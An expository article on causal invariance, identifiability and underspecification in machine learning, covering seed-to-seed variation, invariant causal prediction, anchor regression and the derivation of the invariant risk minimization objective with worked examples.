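# Causal invariance and identifiability: can training data settle which mechanism a model learns?

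## What does fitting the training data leave undecided?

Causal invariance and identifiability are ideas from statistics and the study of causation. A relationship is invariant if it stays the same when the conditions of data collection change. A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one answer for it. Machine learning researchers took up both ideas from about 2016 on because many different rules can fit the same training examples and then disagree about new ones.

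In the usual illustration, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most cows in a collection of labelled photographs stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A neural network trained on these photographs fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned the shortcut of classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery and colleagues, 2018) gave examples of real recognition systems that found cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches.

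A few beach cows in the training set need not rule out the shortcut, even if the model has zero training error. Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesises in *Against All Likelihood* that the network applies the colour rule to most pictures and memorises the labels of the few exceptions. It would then label every training picture correctly but still get every new beach cow wrong.

Lopez-Paz's second example is a network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers. There are eight such numbers, so there are only 64 ordered pairs to add. A lookup table with 64 entries gets all of them right, and so does the carrying rule taught in school. For 1011 + 0110, the carrying rule gives 10001, but the table has no entry. A network could also carry correctly on three digits and fail on four, because the training objective doesn't constrain what it does with four-digit numbers.

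Models that fit the same training data almost perfectly can still perform very differently on longer inputs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the network design behind current language models) to add decimal numbers of up to 40 digits. Ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All reached near-zero training loss and added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On 100-digit sums, the best run got more than 98% right, but accuracy varied widely between runs, and the error analysis excluded two runs with accuracy near zero.

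### Some vocabulary

An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. In the cow example, each country's photographs could be an environment, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one country and 90% in the other. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the environments and chooses the model with the lowest average error. Pooling the photographs erases this difference between the countries. A *spurious feature*, such as the green background, predicts the label in the training data through a relationship that can change or reverse elsewhere.

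A *structural equation model* is a list of equations saying how each variable is produced from its direct causes and noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use one with three lines:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. An *intervention* changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Holding $X_2$ at zero is an intervention that does not affect $Y$, because $X_2$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$.

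Suppose the task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the linear rule with the lowest error is roughly $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$, and with $\sigma^2 = 20$ the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. Both rules give more weight to the effect, $X_2$, than to the cause, $X_1$, because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a little noise. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ the mean squared error is about 0.9, compared with 10 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. If someone intervenes and sets $X_2$ to a million, the low-error rule is wrong by about 900,000, while the error of the $X_1$ rule does not change.

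A quantity is *identifiable* when the data distribution and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as relabelling or rescaling. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can fail in the textbook model of an epidemic, where a disease spreads at rate $\beta$ and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore identify that difference, but neither $\beta$ nor $D$. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ and one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$ both grow at 0.3 a day, but the model predicts that the first peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values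 that gave identical fits to the observed data but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair their fitting procedure returned depended on the starting value of $D$.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification* is the same problem at the scale of a whole training pipeline. Many models fit the training data and the held-out data (examples from the same source, kept back for testing) equally well but behave differently elsewhere, as the two adders do. The 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues is the standard statement of the problem in machine learning, though they credit earlier work on sets of near-equivalent models. They argue that if a pipeline compares models only by held-out score, and many models tie for the best score, the pipeline returns an arbitrary one of them. A model with the right structure may well be in the tied set, but nothing in the pipeline favours it.

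The three-line example above failed for a different reason. There was no tie, because the rule that used $X_2$ had the lower error. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures, and their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model has to use them. In many perception tasks, though, the relevant features are enough to recover the label almost with certainty, so a good model can ignore the background without losing accuracy. If a failure is structural, identically trained models should all show the same defect, whereas underspecified models should differ from one another.

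D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ImageNet, the usual test set, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. They found a similar pattern in language models. They trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Scores on this task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

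All 50 ImageNet models lost more than half their accuracy when images were pixelated, and the results varied by a few points around a low average depending on the seed. Held-out accuracy does not reveal this variation. But most of the drop was common to all the models, so trying more seeds would not have produced one that handles pixelation well.

Recent work has found much wider spreads. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in random seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, never with its coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to compute the angle between two lines drawn through four cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the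 Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, including just two of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. The median model scored 0.89 on unmixed questions, and models that failed the mixed test did as well on unmixed questions as models that passed.

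Yang and Park used a small artificial world because pretraining real language models many times is expensive, so the size of the spread can't be assumed to hold for large systems. Results on larger models are mixed. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model OPT 30B scored 86.0% on one test of sentence understanding and 49.7% on another. It also reports that performance on the training task tracks performance elsewhere to some extent. OPT's scores on unfamiliar test sets fluctuated during training, while those of the newer OLMo2 32B did not. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as large enough that claiming one model beats another requires stronger evidence.

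### New combinations and new territory

The cow on the beach and the four-digit sum are new in different ways. The training photographs contain cows and sand, but rarely or never together. Yang and Park's mixed questions are also new combinations, since every city in them is familiar. But the adder's training data contain no fourth digit. For a new combination, the training data contain examples of each part, and a model that has separated the parts can put them back together. When an input lies outside anything in the training data, the data don't constrain the answer, which depends entirely on the model's design and how it was trained.

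In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits while also training on related tasks, such as addition without carrying, with numbers of up to 32 digits. Addition accuracy was high and stable up to 16 digits. Between 17 and 32 digits, lengths the models had seen only in the related tasks, it varied widely across five models trained on identical data from different starting points. Beyond 32 digits, it stayed low.

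Designers can also turn one kind of novelty into the other. As part of their recipe for 100-digit addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled digit positions during training with markers sampled from a range long enough for the test. A 100-digit sum then contained a longer string of markers, but every marker had appeared in training. Mathematical guarantees for both kinds of novelty depend on assumptions. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) prove that several types of network will handle unseen lengths and unseen combinations if, among other conditions, the network can represent the true function and the training sequences are diverse enough.

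### What "mechanism" and "pin down" mean

"Mechanism" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the process in the world that produces the label, such as the equation for $Y$ above or whatever makes an animal a cow. Lopez-Paz uses this sense when he writes that learning should aim at invariant mechanisms. It can also mean the computation inside the trained model, such as a lookup table or a carrying procedure. A result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. For example, a proof that a predictor must depend on $X_1$ and ignore $X_2$ establishes which inputs matter, but not how the network computes its output from them.

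Yang and Park's models show that similar behaviour can come from different internal computation. They took a model that did badly on the mixed questions and trained it to imitate the next-token predictions of one that did well. The two already agreed on the most likely next token 81% of the time, and imitation raised that to 83 or 84%, but accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 0.07. When Yang and Park instead pulled the weak model's internal activations towards those of the strong one, and kept doing so during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 0.28, and to 0.27 in another weak model. In Pythia-160M, a small public language model, copying activations from a better seed also raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions, from 0.256 to 0.403.

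Whether training data "pin down" what a model learns involves three questions: which rules count as solutions under the training objective, which of those rules the training procedure selects, and what an observer can find out about the result. For the binary adder, the objective does not require carrying, since the table has zero error too. The training procedure might still select carrying every time, for instance because training favours simple rules. An observer who tests only three-digit sums cannot tell whether the model learned to carry or learned the table.

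The result of training may be best described by a probability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that on some tasks the results across seeds cluster into successes and failures, so the average describes hardly any actual model. Zhou and colleagues tested every combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data. They found that some starting weights did well on long sums under almost any ordering and others did not. Picking the best seeds after training is not a dependable remedy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) checked whether seeds that gave provable resistance to small input changes on one test set also did so on another. The correlation never fell below 96.6% for handwritten digits, but it fell as low as 31.1% for a dataset called Mars Frost.

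Examining a model's internals does not always settle which mechanism it learned. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks on toy tasks. They found several different circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation) that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several algorithms that each matched its internal workings equally well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. He picked 12 neurons per question, overwrote every possible subset of them, and recorded when the model's preferred answer flipped. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. In a separate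 test on capital cities, switching off 12 neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so the drop alone did not show that those neurons hold the answer. The choice between explanations can also matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies how such findings change with an analyst's defensible choices, found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

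Training on separate environments changes the objective. If the cow photographs stay sorted by country, a rule based on green backgrounds needs different weights in different countries, and an objective such as invariant risk minimization can penalise it for that. This penalty can't be computed once the photographs are pooled, because it depends on knowing which photographs came from the same country.

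## Why would a relationship that holds across environments be causal?

Economists faced this question decades before machine learning researchers did. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, observed that simple relationships often fitted economic data surprisingly well and then broke down on new data. He compared them to the relationship between the position of a car's gas pedal and the car's top speed. Tests on a flat, dry road would measure this relationship accurately, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed, but it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction would still hold, because they describe how some parts work regardless of what happens in the others.

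Haavelmo called a relationship *autonomous* to the degree that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. He took the term, and many of the ideas around it, from a 1938 paper by the economist Ragnar Frisch. An intervention on one equation leaves the others intact, but a formula derived by combining them with the old equation will generally fail. Haavelmo called such formulas *confluent*. The pedal formula is confluent because it depends on many other relationships holding at the same time. According to Kawalec, the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits Haavelmo with the idea that structural equations represent hypothetical experiments rather than statistical relations.

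A confluent relationship can even point the wrong way. Haavelmo's example is a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates and prices. Prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it holds prices down. Now suppose that for some years the banks raise the rate whenever lending $I$ exceeds saving $S$. Writing $P$ for the price level, $\rho$ for the interest rate and a dot for the rate of change, the two relationships are

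$$\dot P = k(I - S), \qquad \dot\rho = c(I - S), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \dot P = \frac{k}{c}\,\dot\rho,$$

with $k$ and $c$ both positive. Over those years prices and interest rates rise and fall together. Someone who took this for the effect of interest rates would recommend cutting them to hold prices down, and the cut would push prices up.

Haavelmo showed that an equation's form can't establish whether it is autonomous, because two different models can lead to equations of the same form, only one of which survives a change of policy. He also stressed that autonomy is relative to a class of changes, a point that the philosopher James Woodward later built into a general account of causal explanation. Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a relationship may have held for years only because nothing happened that would have broken it. Past stability is therefore evidence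 of autonomy only if something relevant changed while the relationship held, and separate environments can supply such changes.

### Testing every subset

Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relationships was an art. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned part of it into a statistical procedure, *invariant causal prediction*. They assume that the environments may change anything except the equation for the target $Y$, and that no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its direct causes. $Y$ then depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, with the same noise. So the direct causes are one set of predictors with a stable relationship to $Y$, and the procedure looks for all such sets:

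1. Take every subset of the predictors, including the empty set. For each one, test whether a single set of coefficients and a single noise distribution fit all the environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and $\hat S$ is the reported set, then

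$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the procedure wrongly identifies a variable as a direct cause in at most 5% of applications. This is because $S^*$ is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If $S^*$ is not rejected, the intersection of the accepted subsets lies within $S^*$ and so contains only direct causes. The number of subsets doubles with each added predictor, but the guarantee needs no correction for the number of tests because it depends only on the test of $S^*$ being correct.

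The user doesn't need to know what differed between the environments. Splitting one data set by a recorded variable, such as the date of collection, also preserves the guarantee as long as $Y$ doesn't affect that variable. Splitting by $Y$ itself, or by one of its effects, can make the relationship between $Y$ and its causes look different between the parts even though the mechanism is the same.

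### An example with two predictors

Take the three-line model from the previous section, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In environment A, $X_1$ has variance 1, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In environment B, $X_1$ has variance 4 and the noise in $X_2$ also has variance 4, but the equation for $Y$ is the same. With unlimited data, the best linear rule for each subset would be:

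| Predictors used | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The empty set fails because the variance of $Y$ rises from 2 in A to 5 in B. $X_2$ alone fails because its slope, the variance of $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, is 2/3 in A and 5/9 in B. Using both predictors fails because the best rule gives $X_2$ less weight in B, where it is a noisier measure of $Y$. Only $X_1$ has the same coefficient and the same error in both environments, so the procedure returns $X_1$.

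In environment A alone, all four subsets would pass because there would be no second environment to compare with. The four include the empty set, so their intersection is empty and the procedure identifies no causes. The same happens with two environments if only the noise in $X_2$ changes. The variance of $Y$ is then 2 in both, so the empty set passes along with $X_1$. The change rules out $X_2$ as a cause but provides no evidence that $X_1$ is one.

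If only the variance of $X_1$ changes, the empty set fails, and so does $X_2$ alone, because its slope rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The subsets that pass are $X_1$ alone and the pair. The pair's coefficients stay at 0.5 and 0.5 and its error at 0.5, because the equations for $Y$ and $X_2$ haven't changed. The procedure correctly reports $X_1$, the only variable in both passing subsets. But the rule that uses the pair is also stable across the training environments, even though it relies on an effect of $Y$, and it has half the error of the causal rule.

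In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) define invariance for linear models by the two checks in the table, equal coefficients and equal error. They point out that methods designed to return a complete set of causes, unlike invariant causal prediction, can include variables that are not causes when the environments are too alike. They also replace the search through every subset with an optimisation method that can discard many subsets at once. In their experiments, their tests found more of the causes than invariant causal prediction did.

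### When the procedure finds all the causes

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the procedure would find every direct cause, given unlimited data. One sufficient condition is that each predictor has an environment in which it alone is held at a value other than its usual average. A single extra environment is also enough if it rescales the noise in all the predictors by independent random factors. In some systems, a single intervention on one cause is enough, provided that all the other causes feed into it and it feeds into none of them.

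The condition about the average rules out a coincidence. Suppose $Y = P + Q + \text{noise}$, where $P$ averages zero and $Q$ is $-P$ plus noise with the same distribution as $P$. In undisturbed data $P$ cancels out, and $Y$ is the noise in $Q$ plus its own noise. Holding $P$ at zero leaves $Y$ unchanged. Holding $Q$ at zero makes $Y$ equal to $P$ plus its own noise, which has the same distribution as before. The empty set therefore passes in all three environments, and the procedure identifies no causes, even though two of the environments were interventions on direct causes. Holding each variable at a value other than its average would have revealed both.

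If an environment changes the equation for $Y$, the direct causes fail the test. Often every other subset fails too, and the procedure returns no variables. But a wrong subset can pass. Peters and colleagues prove that when this happens, under some further assumptions, the returned variables are still direct or indirect causes of $Y$, not effects of it. They also describe a version of the test that allows hidden variables, but it takes much more computation because ordinary regression no longer gives the right coefficients.

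They compared the procedure with six alternatives on 100 kinds of randomly generated linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. The procedure kept its rate of false reports at or below the guaranteed 5%, while the rate for every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, a method that relies on noise being non-Gaussian, was the best in 54. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, likewise describe testing approaches as conservative and liable to miss causes when data are limited.

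Peters and colleagues applied the same reasoning to measurements from yeast, where one environment consists of unmodified strains and the other of strains that each lack one gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the strains with a missing gene, so the empty set fails. Its relationship with the activity of another gene, YPL273W, does not differ significantly between the two environments, so YPL273W passes on its own. The procedure can therefore return only YPL273W, or nothing if any subset without it also passes.

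### What invariance identifies

The guarantee of invariant causal prediction covers only what the procedure reports. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026), a recent preprint, describes exactly which sets pass. If the equation for $Y$ never changes and the environments are varied enough, the invariant sets are those that contain all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its *descendants*, meaning variables that $Y$ affects directly or indirectly. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, and every other invariant set contains them.

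Larger sets can pass too, as happens if the example also has a variable $X_0$ that causes $X_1$ and affects the other variables only through it. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_0$ adds no information about $Y$, so the best rule that uses both gives $X_0$ a coefficient of zero in every environment. The pair is therefore as stable as $X_1$ alone. This doesn't harm prediction, since with enough data the two sets lead to the same rule. It does matter for identifying the causes of $Y$, because invariance alone gives no reason to exclude $X_0$.

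Patel splits "varied enough" into two conditions that can fail separately. The first is that leaving out any direct cause makes the relationship unstable. In the example, this fails when only the noise in $X_2$ changes, so sets that are too small pass and the intersection shrinks. The second is that including any descendant makes the relationship unstable. This fails when only $X_1$ changes, which is why the pair of $X_1$ and $X_2$ passed. The intersection is still correct in that case, but a method that picks the most accurate invariant set would choose the pair.

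Zhang, Shen and Zhang give similar numerical conditions for a linear model with Gaussian noise. Leaving out causes of $Y$ is detectable if their total contribution to the mean or variance of $Y$ differs between environments. In the example, the contribution of $X_1$ to the variance goes from 1 to 4. Including an effect of $Y$ is detectable if the square of the effect's coefficient on $Y$, divided by the effect's noise variance, differs between environments. For $X_2$ this ratio goes from 1 to 0.25. These conditions are sufficient, but checking them directly would require knowing the true model.

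Patel checked the characterisation on eight artificial systems, each with eight predictors, three of them direct causes of $Y$. As the theory predicts, between 92% and 100% of the sets made by adding one harmless variable to the direct causes passed the test. With 500 samples, every relevant decision was correct in only 38% of the systems, meaning that the direct causes passed and every smaller set failed. With 2,000 samples, this rose to 88%. These percentages are rough because there were so few systems.

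A second experiment had 1,000 candidate predictors and four true causes. With 2,000 samples, the lasso, a standard regression method that pooled the environments, found all four causes but also listed six variables that were not causes. As the error guarantee would suggest, linear invariant causal prediction listed no false causes but found only half of the true ones.

But the guarantee assumes a valid test, and Patel found that valid tests are hard to build. Strong interventions make it easy to tell stable relationships from unstable ones, but they also push the predictors into different ranges in different environments. That leaves few examples with similar predictor values to compare, so a difference in the predictors can look like a difference in the relationship. Two natural designs were meant to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time, but one rejected it in 49% of trials and the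 other in all of them. The design Patel settled on had error rates between 6% and 9%. In the larger experiment, with 1,000 samples, its intersections contained 0.38 false causes on average, because the test had sometimes rejected the true set. All of Patel's experiments used synthetic data.

### Limited and unlimited shifts

When only $X_1$ changed, the rule $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ was stable and had an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal rule. If the variance of the noise in $X_2$ changes to $v$, the error of the two-predictor rule becomes $0.25 + 0.25v$, while the causal rule's stays at 1. The causal rule is better only if $v$ exceeds 3. At $v = 100$, the two-predictor rule has an error of about 25.

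If there is no limit on the interventions, only the causal rule has bounded error. Consider any rule $aX_1 + bX_2$. Holding $X_2$ at a value $t$ adds $b^2t^2$ to its error, which grows without limit unless $b = 0$. With $b = 0$, holding $X_1$ at $t$ adds $(1-a)^2t^2$, which grows without limit unless $a = 1$. The only rule left is $X_1$ itself. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) explains that, for linear models in general, the causal coefficients give the smallest worst-case error of any linear rule over all possible interventions on the predictors. On the training distribution, the causal rule usually does worse than ordinary least squares, and sometimes much worse.

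Real changes are seldom unlimited, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise. An *anchor* is a variable that comes from outside the system, such as a label for the environment. Their method splits a rule's error into the part that the anchor predicts (with environment labels, the average error in each environment) and the remainder. It then chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{part predicted by the anchor})^2\big].$$

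With $\gamma = 1$, the method is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises rules whose average error differs between environments. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the estimates approach the causal coefficients if the anchor affects $Y$ only through the predictors and moves them in enough different ways.

In their example the anchor $A$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $H$ is a hidden variable that affects both $X$ and $Y$:

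$$X \leftarrow A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \text{noise}.$$

$H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but the least-squares slope is 1.67, because a high $X$ is also a sign of a high $H$. If a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$ in the equation for $X$, a rule with slope $b$ has the error $(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2(1+t^2) + 1$. For three choices of slope this gives:

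| Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (ordinary least squares) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 1.29 (anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$) | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 (causal effect) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal slope has the same error whatever happens to $X$, but least squares has a lower error for shifts of up to 2, and anchor regression does for shifts of up to about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises exactly the worst-case error over a limited set of shifts. In this example, $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts of up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means judging how far future conditions will depart from those in training.

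The limit applies to the direction of shifts as well as their size. The theorem covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the system during training, and a larger $\gamma$ covers larger shifts in those directions but adds no new directions. If the training environments never disturbed some variable, the theorem gives no guarantee for later environments that disturb it.

The causal rule's guarantee covers only interventions on the predictors. Suppose that in the example the shift $t$ affects the hidden variable $H$ and leaves the equation for $X$ unchanged. The error of the causal slope is then $5 + 4t^2$, compared with about $3.7 + 1.8t^2$ for least squares. Least squares does better because it uses the information $X$ carries about $H$, which the causal slope discards. In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal slope did worse than both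 least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Which rule is most reliable therefore depends on which changes are possible, as with Haavelmo's autonomy.

Subset testing and anchor regression both work with variables that someone has already measured and named. The cow photographs consist of pixels, and the same pixel can show part of a cow in one picture and grass in another. No fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the animal's shape, so a method that selects inputs cannot separate the cow from the pasture.

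## How does invariant risk minimization work?

Subset testing doesn't work on photographs because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causation presumably happens between the real things the camera captured, not between pixels. A search through subsets of pixels would also take too long to finish. A 28 by 28 picture has 784 pixels and therefore about $10^{236}$ subsets.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) constructs its own variables. It splits a predictor into a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a final rule $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $\Phi$ could be every layer except the last. Training looks for a representation for which the same final rule is best in every environment. A feature that measures the animal's shape should pass this test, and one that measures greenness should fail.

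Data from different environments is often mixed before training. The US standards agency NIST collected handwritten digits from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular data set derived from that collection, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling discards the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

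### The definition and the objective

Write $R^e(f)$ for the average error of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. A representation $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* if some single rule $w$ has the lowest possible error in all the environments at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the best rule returns the average label of examples with the same features. The definition therefore requires that average to be the same in every environment. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, also states the condition for classifiers as a conditional independence, $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment. This means that once the features are known, the environment a picture came from provides no further information about its label.

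Invariance isn't enough by itself. If cows make up half the pictures in every country, a representation that outputs the same number for every picture passes the test and predicts nothing. IRM therefore looks for the lowest total error among the predictors that pass:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

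This is a two-level problem. Checking one candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment, and changing $\Phi$ changes the solutions.

### Two noise levels

The three-line model from the first section, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, is Example 1 in the IRM paper. The training environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, the variance of both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in both. With unlimited data, the best linear rules are:

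| Predictors used | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Error at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Error at $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The rule that uses $X_1$ alone is the only one with the same weights in both environments, apart from the rule that always predicts zero. The rules that use $X_2$ have much lower errors, but only when $\sigma^2$ is large. In a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the rule fitted to the pooled data has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the causal rule.

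Arjovsky and colleagues find that four existing approaches all miss the causal rule. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives weights of about 0.06 and 0.94, a compromise between the two joint regressions.

Worst-case training minimises the error in whichever environment has the highest error, sometimes after subtracting a baseline for each. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, its solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. In this example, any such average behaves like a single environment with $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ stays between 0.91 and 0.95. Without baselines, the noisier environment always has the higher error, so the method learns the rule that is best for that environment.

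A third family of methods, from the field of domain adaptation, looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment. The variance of $X_1$ doubles from one environment to the other, so these methods would reject the cause itself. In fact no linear feature would survive. The variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2 + b^2\big] + b^2,$$

which changes with $\sigma^2$ unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

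Invariant causal prediction tests whether the residuals, the errors left over after prediction, have the same distribution in every environment. The residuals of the causal rule have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects $X_1$. It also rejects the other three subsets and returns nothing. The change in noise doesn't violate IRM's condition, which concerns only the best prediction, because the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is $X_1$ at any noise level. Arjovsky and colleagues allow a wider class of environments than invariant causal prediction does. The average of $Y$ given its direct causes must stay the same, but the variance around that average may change within a finite range.

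IRM selects the causal rule in this example. A representation that passes on both variables, or only $X_2$, needs a different final rule in each environment. Passing on only $X_1$ satisfies the condition with a total error of 30, and passing on nothing satisfies it with a total error of 60.

### From the ideal problem to IRMv1

To train a network on the two-level problem, Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the strict condition with a penalty, weighted by a number $\lambda$, for how far $w$ is from being the best rule in each environment.

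Using the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best rule as the penalty, though an obvious choice, works badly. Suppose the representation outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and $w$ uses only the first. If $c$ is small but not zero, the environment's best rule has a large weight on $cX_2$ to offset the small $c$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $c = 0.01$, that weight is 91. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, then drops to zero at $c = 0$, the correct value. A method that adjusts $c$ in small steps to reduce the penalty would move $c$ away from zero.

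Their remedy is to measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the best least-squares rule:

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)\,Y] \big\|^2.$$

In the same case this equals $100c^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$.

The new penalty has a loophole. Halving all the features and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the expression inside the norm, so training could shrink the penalty towards zero without making anything more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$. This costs nothing in principle, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. For linear predictors they prove that a single fixed number is enough, and they choose 1.0. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and the objective, called IRMv1, is

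$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

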